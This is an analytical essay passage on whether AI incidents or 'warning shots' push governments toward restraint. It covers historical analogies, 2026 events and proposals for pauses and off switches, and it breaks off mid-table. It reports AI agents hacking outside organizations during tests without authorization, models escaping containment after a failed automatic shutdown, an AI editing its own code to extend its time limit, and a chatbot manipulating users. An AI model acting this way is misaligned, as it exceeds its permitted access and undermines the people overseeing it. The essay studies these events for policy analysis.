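The documents confirm that some officials were ready to act against Iraq. *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002*, part of the official British inquiry into the Iraq war, cites testimony from Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser. At the first Camp David meeting after the attacks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked what to do about Iraq, and his deputy Paul Wolfowitz argued for striking it in "this round" of the war on terrorism. A Pentagon paper for the meeting listed Iraq as a priority target alongside Al Qaida and the Taliban. By late November, according to documents published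 by the National Security Archive (2010), Rumsfeld was ordering plans for removing the Iraqi government, and the first of his talking points was "Focus on WMD". The invasion began in March 2003, 18 months after the attacks.

This suggests that officials can use an incident to pursue an existing goal that has little to do with it, and that voters may go along. In 2003 about seven in ten Americans thought it likely that Saddam Hussein was personally involved in the September 11 attacks. Campaigners for a halt therefore might not need a disaster that involves superintelligence, or even anything resembling it.

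But Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz already ran the Pentagon, while Sanders and Casar, who want to ban superintelligence, are two members of Congress who run no department. Officials also find it easier to rally a frightened country against a foreign dictator than against its own most valuable companies, whose shares many voters own and whose products they use every day. And a halt requires China's agreement, whereas the Iraq war didn't depend on a rival power's cooperation.

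The analogy fits a race with China better than it fits a halt. An official who already wants the American laboratories to move faster, under closer government direction, could use almost any alarming event to justify it, much as Wolfowitz used September 11. The official could point to a foreign rival and start by using an existing law, the Defense Production Act.

### Preparation, ridicule and false alarms

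Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an incident moves only people who already have a way to understand it. In her view, they must know beforehand that such an event would be evidence of danger, recognize it quickly when it comes, and see what to do next. She gives her own response to ChatGPT as an example. She knew enough linguistics to believe that computers were nowhere near holding a conversation, and enough about AI to see what it would mean if they could. While millions of people asked ChatGPT for recipes, she quit her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months.

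To show what happens without preparation, she imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would minimize suffering and cost. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some commentators are debating whether those patients should have been on life support. The next such story causes less alarm because people think they have heard it before.

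Elmore's account of her own reaction is good evidence that preparation can help, but one person's history can't show that it is necessary. A decade of Cold War politics, rather than any campaign about satellites, prepared Americans to fear Sputnik. By 1957 most were vaguely aware of the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs and of a long-range missile test that August, but they weren't very worried. Sputnik frightened the public at once, although an American admiral dismissed it as a hunk of iron that almost anyone could launch. People already feared the Soviet Union, so they didn't need a campaigner to tell them that a rocket able to lift a satellite might carry a warhead. Decades of films about rogue machines may have prepared people for an AI escape in a similar way.

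More fundamentally, people do not agree on which events count as warning shots. Gwern (2024), in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." The example was Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened and tried to manipulate its users in 2023. Some people saw this as an early sign of AI that turns on humans, while others saw a minor bug, which Microsoft patched. People set Sydney's outbursts to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". An AI that is too weak to do harm will usually look ridiculous when it tries.

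Gwern compares this to major industrial accidents, where investigators often find a long series of earlier faults that workers had ignored because nothing bad followed. A near miss can show that the danger is real, but it can just as easily persuade people that the system is safe, since it survived. A promise to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore means very little unless people say beforehand what would convince them. AI safety researchers informally did something like this, as many expected that catching a model pretending to share its developers' goals would be a reason to stop. When Anthropic found such behaviour in an experiment, experts argued about what it meant, and development continued.

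Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related problem in *The Lemoine Effect*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer who was widely ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. The Lemoine effect is that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, before the technology justifies it. Others correctly dismiss the alarm, then find it hard to take the same warning seriously when the technology has improved. In one of their examples, an AI built by the Japanese company Sakana to do scientific research tried to edit its own code to give itself more time for a task. The attempt was too feeble to frighten anyone, so later attempts will seem familiar.

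This is a convincing description of some alarms, but MIRI's own history is evidence against a strong version of it. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the early 2000s, when hardly any AI researchers took the idea seriously. By 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and two years later his book was a bestseller. Society can evidently come to take seriously an alarm it once dismissed. But that took about twenty years, and governments may have only a few.

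Elmore wants campaigners to teach people, before a disaster occurs, what dangerous AI would look like. If campaigners do this by raising the alarm about every lying chatbot, they may cause the Lemoine effect, the indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They can partly avoid this by saying that today's incident is harmless and explaining which future event would not be. That message is more honest but less likely to get news coverage.

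### The case for a large, clear disaster

Many people still expect a terrible enough event to end the complacency, and this has some historical precedent. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Congress passed it in 1938, within a year of the deaths, and manufacturers then had to show regulators that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. ControlAI wants a similar requirement for AI.

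Germany went further after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's nuclear power stations in 2010. Days after the accident, it ordered the oldest reactors offline, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The accident had harmed nobody in Germany and had not made German reactors any more dangerous. Voters can fear a technology more than the evidence warrants, which would help campaigners for restraint even if an AI accident revealed little about superintelligence.

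But Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and a previous government had agreed to a phase-out a decade earlier. France had the same news but a far larger nuclear industry, and it kept most of its reactors. This supports Elmore's point about preparation. It also makes an international halt look less likely, because the country with more to lose reacted less.

A large disaster would remove only one of the three obstacles to turning an incident into restraint. Thousands of deaths would overcome habituation, at least for a while, but they would not settle who or what was to blame, just as Covid's deaths did not. People would be angrier, but they would also want more protection, so an AI company offering better defences would gain customers.

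Even an enormous, unambiguous event can make governments go faster. The year after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in what became known as the Baruch Plan. The negotiations failed, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other with an advantage, and an arms race followed. But the bomb did what its owners wanted. An AI that escaped and killed people would show that its owners could not control it, and a government would have much less reason to hurry to acquire something like that. The best argument that a disaster would lead to restraint therefore depends more on the kind of disaster than on its size. It would have to be a visible loss of control that the developer could not plausibly fix by the next release.

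### Restraint for one plan, speed for another

The same reaction can be good news for one plan and fatal to another.

| Main response to the incident | MIRI's halt | ControlAI's licensing | Aschenbrenner's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at AI companies | Helps, if China also acts | Helps | Helps if officials take over the laboratories, hurts if they close them |
| Better defences | Does little | May replace licensing | Helps slightly, by bringing companies and officials together |
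| Fear of a rival state | Defeats it | Strengthens calls for exemptions | Helps most |
| Indifference | Leaves only persuasion | Leaves only persuasion | Delays it |

A Chinese cyberattack, a stolen model, an astonishing new weapon and most other alarming incidents would strengthen Aschenbrenner's case for a government-led project. The main exception is an American laboratory losing control of its own model. He could argue that this proves the need for military discipline, but legislators might question spending trillions to build a stronger model.

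Licensing depends less than a halt does on whether an incident pushes governments toward restraint or toward racing. A government that wants to win a race may still want to know which companies are training large models and how well they guard them, so fear of China could lead it to adopt some of the inspections and security rules that ControlAI proposes. It would be much less likely to adopt the proposed ban on AI that improves other AI, because such AI would help it win the race.

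As a forecast, *AI 2027* does not need either response, since its two endings cover both.

A halt needs the most specific reaction. The American and Chinese governments would both have to see the AI, rather than each other, as the threat, and at about the same time. One writer on AI governance describes a valley between ignorance and full understanding. Officials who know little about advanced AI may regulate it because they are worried about jobs or children. Officials who grasp that it could be militarily decisive, but not that it might escape everyone's control, are the most likely to race. A frightening incident could move a government from ignorance into the valley. Some people hope that national security reasoning alone could get officials across it, if they decided that anyone's superintelligence, including their own, would endanger the country. The United States and the Soviet Union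 limited missile defences in 1972 on roughly this logic. But an official who believes that data centres could be hidden or protected from any inspection would draw the opposite conclusion.

On MIRI's view, then, an incident that fails to produce restraint can do harm as well as waste an opportunity. In the invented example of 100 incidents, 20 led to restraint, while 30 led governments and companies to build more AI for defence. If those 30 also shortened the time left before superintelligence, a supporter of a halt could reasonably prefer no incident to a random one, unless each success did much more good than each failure did harm.

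## How governments and companies reacted to the AI events of 2026

Two cases from 2026 provide a test of these arguments. In April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos had reached a milestone in hacking ability. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later admitted to intrusions by their own models. Nobody died in either case, so the two cases show how governments and companies react to frightening news but are only weak evidence of how they would react to a disaster.

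### Claude Mythos and the White House

Before Mythos, the Trump administration mostly treated AI safety as an excuse for regulation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That June, the administration dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute.

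Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026. The model had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By early May, officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release, much like the one Trump had abolished. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed institute early access to their models. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. But the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, while other officials were trying to remove Anthropic's models from the government.

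Trump signed a weaker version of the new policy after the industry objected. He called off a planned signing of the review order at the last minute on May 21, and the version he signed in early June cut the review period from 90 days to 30, as The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* reports. According to Fortune (2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had warned him that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice.

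Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much harsher step, telling Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline for several weeks to comply. Trump soon softened his position, saying in a June interview with Axios (2026) that he was not sure he needed powers such as the Defense Production Act and that Anthropic had so far been very responsible.

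The suspension had drawbacks that should worry supporters of restraint. In an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators complained that a blacklisted Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. They argued that customers who could lose an American model overnight might switch to Chinese ones.

Mythos therefore changed policy within weeks, without anyone being harmed. The change came from the executive branch, where a few officials could act under existing powers. Congress passed no legislation. The officials restricted the use of a finished model, whereas a halt or a licence would have to restrict training.

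### The intrusions and the order of events

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, it called it an unprecedented cyber incident. Five weeks later, it published its full account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had also entered a customer's application on Modal, another AI cloud company, and taken administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was.

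Many of the agents already had the answer they needed, but kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. At least one noted in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorized. Mythos had shown what an AI could do if someone told it to, but this incident is much closer to what MIRI and ControlAI fear because the models picked their own targets.

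More disclosures followed every few weeks. Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. That month, Australians learned that in June an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government site for Medicare statistics.

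Several of the responses began before the public knew about any of this:

| Date in 2026 | Response | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| July | Illinois enacts audits of large AI developers | The legislature normally finishes its session in May |
| July 23 | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Their draft was dated July 13 |
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism on June 4 |
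| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training | A new model, Astra, was also raising concern |
| September 3 | Five state legislators issue a joint statement | They had already sponsored AI safety laws |
| September 10 | Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI becomes public | Nothing comparable |
| Early September | California enacts two laws on AI assessors and auditors | Both bills dated from 2025 |
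| September 20 | OpenAI pauses its strongest models | Some restrictions from the first pause |
| September 29 | News breaks that bipartisan Senate talks have stalled | The talks had become public on September 10 |
| October 5 | New York's City Council holds a hearing on AI safety | The state already had a safety law |

The Illinois law, the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, is the easiest to mistake for a reaction to the breach because of when it was signed. The Kill Switch Act also looks like a reaction, since its sponsors cited Hugging Face when they introduced it, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the draft was three days older than Hugging Face's first public report. The bill would require companies to report only certain severe events that happened outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during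 a structured test, so the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

### Companies ask for a brake

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools the world would need to slow automated AI research. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The list had grown to 1,324 names by August 2, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

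The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes from the comments they left beside their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the companies would design something voluntary before the government stepped in. The range of these views makes the statement poor evidence of support for any particular policy, though it is good evidence of shared worry.

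The statement's signatories were chiefly worried about AI that designs its own successors, not about the breach. Anthropic had raised that concern in June, when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The organizers had probably started collecting signatures before OpenAI's disclosure, since the statement appeared only a week later with more than 1,200 names from rival companies. The breach may still have persuaded some people to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally."

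OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. The breach was one of two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down. The other was early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might cross the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, barely two weeks after announcing the pause. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

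The second pause has a clearer cause. On September 20 an internal OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also chose not to resume training the model that had escaped. The escape explains that decision better than any new product or political event does. But the pause ended on October 1, and OpenAI alone decided when its fixes were good enough.

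A longer pause would need rivals to join in. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the possibility at a staff meeting in September. When he and Amodei publicly called for slower development, they drew an antitrust lawsuit, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law. The companies' appeals to Washington therefore make practical sense, whether or not they are sincere.

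On September 9, OpenAI's global affairs chief announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company wanted mandatory federal safety rules and now supported some state bills it had previously declined to endorse. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities and did not mention Hugging Face. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to such appeals by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

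### Seven quiet weeks, then a rush in Congress

The US government's first response to the OpenAI breach was mild. Trump told reporters on July 29 that his administration was "looking at controls" but that he did not want to restrict developers and come second to China. *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach* (Sen, 2026) reported that Altman met senators the same day and discussed the hack only briefly. House Democrats asked OpenAI for a briefing two days later. In August the White House described its voluntary review framework to a handful of companies but did not publish it, and a non-profit group later sued to see it.

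In their September 3 statement, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and three colleagues from New York, Illinois and California (2026) wrote that the models' behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all." Employees had asked the government for help in July, but the legislators directed their main demand at the companies. They wanted the laboratories to negotiate a slower pace among themselves and let outsiders verify it, because they thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

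Congress became much more active on AI in the week of September 8. That day, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Two days later, news emerged that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people close to the talks who said Coxon's resignation was the main motive.

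Hawley's investigation shows how the two causes became mixed. It concerned the breach, and he called OpenAI's conduct of the test "reckless." But Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that his letter to Altman also quoted the Anthropic researchers' estimates of extinction risk. The breach had by then been public for seven weeks. A resignation that revealed no new accident apparently did more than the breach to start serious negotiations, perhaps because people could now connect the two.

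US senators were considering a fairly strong bill that would legally require AI developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm and let the commerce secretary demand proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have let the government stop unsafe releases but would also have overridden state AI laws. More than a dozen advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, objected to giving up state laws in exchange for federal rules. In a letter of September 16, published by ARI (2026), they cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and asked for binding federal standards that left states free to go further.

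According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), the negotiators were disagreeing within a day of the first report, and the talks had stalled by September 29. Meanwhile, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) names Trump's opposition as an obstacle to consensus. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We can't pause," giving as the administration's reason that the Chinese would not pause and that nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead.

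By early December Congress had not passed an AI safety law, and no group of governments had agreed to slow development. California, which had gone furthest, will designate independent bodies by 2028 to assess new models and open a register of AI auditors by 2029. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may revive the issue in Congress, since House Democrats had been planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power.

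### Public opinion before and after

If the incidents had galvanized the public, polls should show a jump. Three organizations asked Americans nearly the same question about the speed of AI development:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 8% |

Pew's poll came before Mythos, YouGov's came between Mythos and the breach, and AP-NORC's came after most of the disclosures, a few days after OpenAI's second escape. The February and September figures are almost identical. However, 16% of respondents in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Without the unsure respondents, Pew's "too fast" share rises to 75%.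 Opinion may therefore have become slightly less hostile, although different panels and slightly different wording could explain a gap of that size.

The Pew Research Center (2026) allows a better comparison because it asked the same question before and after Mythos. In June 2025, 50% of Americans said AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In June 2026, more than two months after Mythos, 52% did. The latest poll had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so Mythos had little visible effect on this measure. Quinnipiac University recorded a much larger change before either case. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Respondents were increasingly worried about jobs and education.

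In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Without a result for the same question from before July, the poll cannot show whether concern changed. People can also hold this fear without acting on it. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that, in a survey from around the start of June, 27% of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

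The incidents probably did not create the public's unease, though they may have made it more useful to politicians. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump's stated priorities are roughly the reverse, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The Democrats have not gained much from this. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party.

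### Scoring the two cases

The eight conditions for a successful warning shot give a rough way to compare the two events. The first, that the event be likely, no longer distinguishes them because both happened.

| Condition | Claude Mythos | The intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral | To security officials | Weakly |
| Sudden | Yes | At first, then a steady trickle |
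| Unexpected | To the White House | To most people |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash against AI development | Little | Some, mainly in Congress and the laboratories |
| A response ready, with advocates placed to promote it | Yes, for testing | Partly |

If Kokotajlo is right that AI research will probably be fully automated around the end of 2028, governments had about 29 months to act after the July disclosure. That is enough time for a law that takes 18 months, but not if serious work on it starts only after the next incident.

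Attribution was easier than predicted in most discussions of warning shots. OpenAI identified its own models, published a long report and used the phrase "warning shot." The intrusions did less to meet the condition that a warning shot be visceral. Most people have never heard of Hugging Face, and the intrusions did not disrupt daily life as a petrol shortage would.

Backlash is the hardest to score because the same event also increased demand for AI. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing to build AI defences. During the attack, his company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones kept refusing to help with the forensic work. A company could conclude from this that it needs AI with fewer restrictions. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Swanson (2026) of the Heritage Foundation,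 a conservative think tank, argued in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that new Chinese models should shake America out of its "fashionable AI fears."

Mythos led to more government action than the intrusions did, mainly because Washington already had a testing institute, a discarded review process it could copy, and export rules that officials could apply in a day. After the intrusions, advocates had several bills but didn't agree on which to pass, and the president, whose support they needed, opposed them.

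### Which plan's expectations fit

Aschenbrenner was right that a display of capability, without any deaths, could frighten officials who had laughed at the subject a year earlier. But they responded with inspections instead of the building he expected. *AI 2027* fits the form of the response better. Its officials tighten security around each new model, and Congress pays attention only when an insider speaks out. Coxon had no secret memo, but his resignation had a similar effect. In the scenario's race ending, the President then refuses to slow down for fear of China. The fit counts for less than it might seem, though, because a scenario with two endings is easier to match than a plan with one.

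MIRI expected a shock to help mostly people who were already worried, and most of the legislators who took the lead after July had a record on AI. Bores and his co-signatories had written safety laws, and Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing for advanced AI in 2023. Cruz had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and the draft he was negotiating would have overridden state laws. The crisis may have given him a new way to pursue an old goal, as September 11 did for officials who already wanted to invade Iraq.

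Of all the responses to AI incidents so far, the Senate draft also came closest to ControlAI's plan, because it would have let the government block a release, which is one part of a licensing system. But the government would have stepped in later than ControlAI wants, when the dangerous model might already exist.

### Why two cases cannot settle the cause

Any of several events in the week before the bipartisan bill became public could have influenced a senator, and the senators themselves might not know which did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced a proof of one of mathematics' most famous open problems, and its chief scientist warned that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Coxon resigned, and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about new evidence that its agents had hijacked public websites. An election eight weeks away could also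 have influenced the senators.

Mythos also affected the reaction to the breach. Officials who had spent the spring worrying about Mythos were better prepared to understand what OpenAI's agents had done, which may have made their reaction stronger. Or they may have reacted less strongly because Mythos had already made them less easily alarmed. It is impossible to tell which without knowing how they would have reacted if Anthropic had never announced the model.

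Much of the testimony about causes comes from people with an interest in the answer. OpenAI wanted federal rules, so it had reason to describe the moment as an opportunity. The sources who credited Coxon wanted the negotiations they were describing to succeed. Even if everyone was candid, the record supports at least two explanations. Presidents in general may respond to AI capabilities, and legislators to disclosures. Alternatively, this president may act on anything that looks like a hacking threat to the country, and Congress may become more active before elections whatever the cause.

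It is also early to judge the effects. A law that took as long as the one after the Exxon Valdez spill would be enacted in December 2027, and Birkland's two-year period for judging an event's effects runs until July 2028.

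## Preparing laws and verification before the will exists

The US government could react to Claude Mythos within weeks because it already had suitable institutions and rules. Some researchers want governments to be similarly prepared for the much bigger task of slowing or stopping AI development. They would build the means now, for governments to use once the political will exists. Their position falls between waiting for an incident and demanding a halt or licensing immediately.

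The case for preparing early has three premises. The first is that crises are short, so a government that starts designing inspections only after an incident may finish after public fear has faded. The second is that governments in a crisis adopt policies that are already prepared. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by citing the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. The third is that preparation takes less political will than restraint, because legislators can fund inspection equipment without closing any data centres.

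Experience supports the first two fairly well. Years of earlier talks made it possible to agree on a test-ban treaty quickly after the Cuban missile crisis. But the policies that are ready when a crisis comes also determine what kind of response it produces. The officials who reacted to Mythos used tools for controlling finished models because they had those ready and had none for limiting training.

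In the earlier illustrative odds, the chance of restraint was 2% with two years left and governments needing 18 months to respond. If preparation cuts the response to three months, the chance rises to 6–7%. If having a policy ready also doubles the share of early incidents that lead to restraint, it reaches 13%. That is a big improvement, but restraint remains unlikely and still depends on an incident.

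### MIRI's off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda of about 400 questions from MIRI's technical governance team, describes an "off switch" for AI, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure the world would need to halt AI development on demand. Governments would have to know where the advanced chips are and be able to check how their owners use them. They would also need legal powers to order a halt and an emergency plan that sets out who does what. MIRI's draft agreement would use much the same infrastructure but impose its bans immediately.

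The team expects the world to need a halt, but argues that people who doubt this should still want the ability to call one. Governments could also use the monitoring against terrorists, or to keep AI from destabilizing relations between rival powers. An official can therefore support the off switch without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, so it is much easier to ask for than a halt.

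Building an off switch is still a lot to ask. A switch that works in only one country would leave that country's rivals free to continue, so China would have to accept some monitoring too. MIRI's list of questions includes how to persuade the different parties to build the switch, and the team rates its preferred strategy as difficult to implement. Better algorithms would also make the switch less effective over time, as they would a halt, unless governments kept extending the monitoring to smaller clusters of chips.

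The infrastructure does not determine what a government does with it. A president who knows where every large cluster is could order them all to stop, or could seize them for a national project. MIRI's team considers such a project a high risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but the team's proposed off switch would make one easier to organize.

### A deal with China in 2029

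The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has written a much more detailed plan. It published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and the announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, and the United States and China delay it until 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the plan, gives the main steps:

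1. In 2027 Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little.
2. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget.
3. In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes a deal, which China accepts. All new training stops while each side inspects the other.
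4. In 2030 research restarts under shared rules, with nearly all of it open to the public.
5. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the governments pause again so that researchers can solve alignment.
6. In 2040 regulators allow a careful advance to superintelligence.

The inspections start crudely, with public declarations by companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $100 million. Within a year the declarations cover every company with more than about 2,800. By the end of 2029 each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Both governments fit devices to each other's data centres to confirm that the chips are answering customers' questions and not training new models. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first round of this hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

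The team also planned for the deal's collapse. After a few years of peaceful construction, both countries would own far more chips, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a hundred times as much computing power might make AI research ten times as fast. A race resumed then would be more dangerous than the one the deal had stopped. So the plan puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them and the owner would rather destroy them than lose them. It also gives both governments kill switches. If the deal failed, each side would have roughly the hardware it had in 2029.

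Plan S ("shut it all down") is the team's name for a long halt, and of the team's alternatives it is the closest to what MIRI wants. Alexander gives three reasons to prefer Plan A. First, arms agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down before it expired in 2026. Second, a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build something dangerous after a little over a decade. Third, ordinary technical progress would eventually let a university laboratory build something dangerous too. Plan A also offers voters more, since under it AI keeps improving for years and the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. The two plans could still end up similar, because Plan A lets the second pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

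### What moves the two governments

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "assumes the government does what we recommend". In it, the American government is wise by assumption, while China and everyone else are supposed to behave realistically.

The story contains pressures that might push a real president the same way. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, says that several "Mythos moments" convince Washington that it is losing control. These are capability milestones and need not involve any deaths. Job losses and enormous spending on data centres also keep AI in the news. China's leaders have also been worrying about social upheaval and rogue AI. They know they are behind, so they would prefer an enforced tie to a race they expect to lose.

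Without the Mythos moments, AI would probably still dominate the 2028 election, and the winner might still approach China. But officials would be less frightened, and they might make the approach later or ask for less. The scenario has little time to spare, because the deal comes in 2029 and companies would otherwise fully automate AI research in 2030. On that timetable, Plan A probably requires capability milestones, or economic disruption sudden enough to have the same effect, though it doesn't require a harmful incident.

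It also requires a president who draws the right conclusion from the events. The candidates in the scenario debate several policies, including racing ahead and sabotaging China's programme, and nothing they have lived through favours a deal over the other options. One reader of the announcement thought the same election could easily lead to nationalization, since taking over unpopular companies is a simpler promise than a treaty and the Defense Production Act already exists. Aschenbrenner would expect something like nationalization.

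Outside the story, the team relies more openly on a crisis. Alexander says the team released Plan A in the spirit of Milton Friedman's advice, so that governments would have a better option than improvising when a crisis came.

Kokotajlo's estimates give some idea of how much an incident might help. Lawfare's host reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A at 18%, up from 15%, and the chance of an all-out race at 20%, down from 30%. Most of the probability taken from racing therefore went to responses other than Plan A. The incident may not explain the whole change, because Kokotajlo was also encouraged by the AI employees' statement on pacing.

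### The authors' own odds

Hamamoto reports that five of the plan's authors put the chance of Plan A at between 3% and 15%. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for a broader target, Plan A "or something like it". The table also includes Eli Lifland's estimates of how likely each course would be to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States tried it from early 2029. Lifland, one of the five, has little confidence in the exact numbers.

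| Plan | Main idea | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that it happens |
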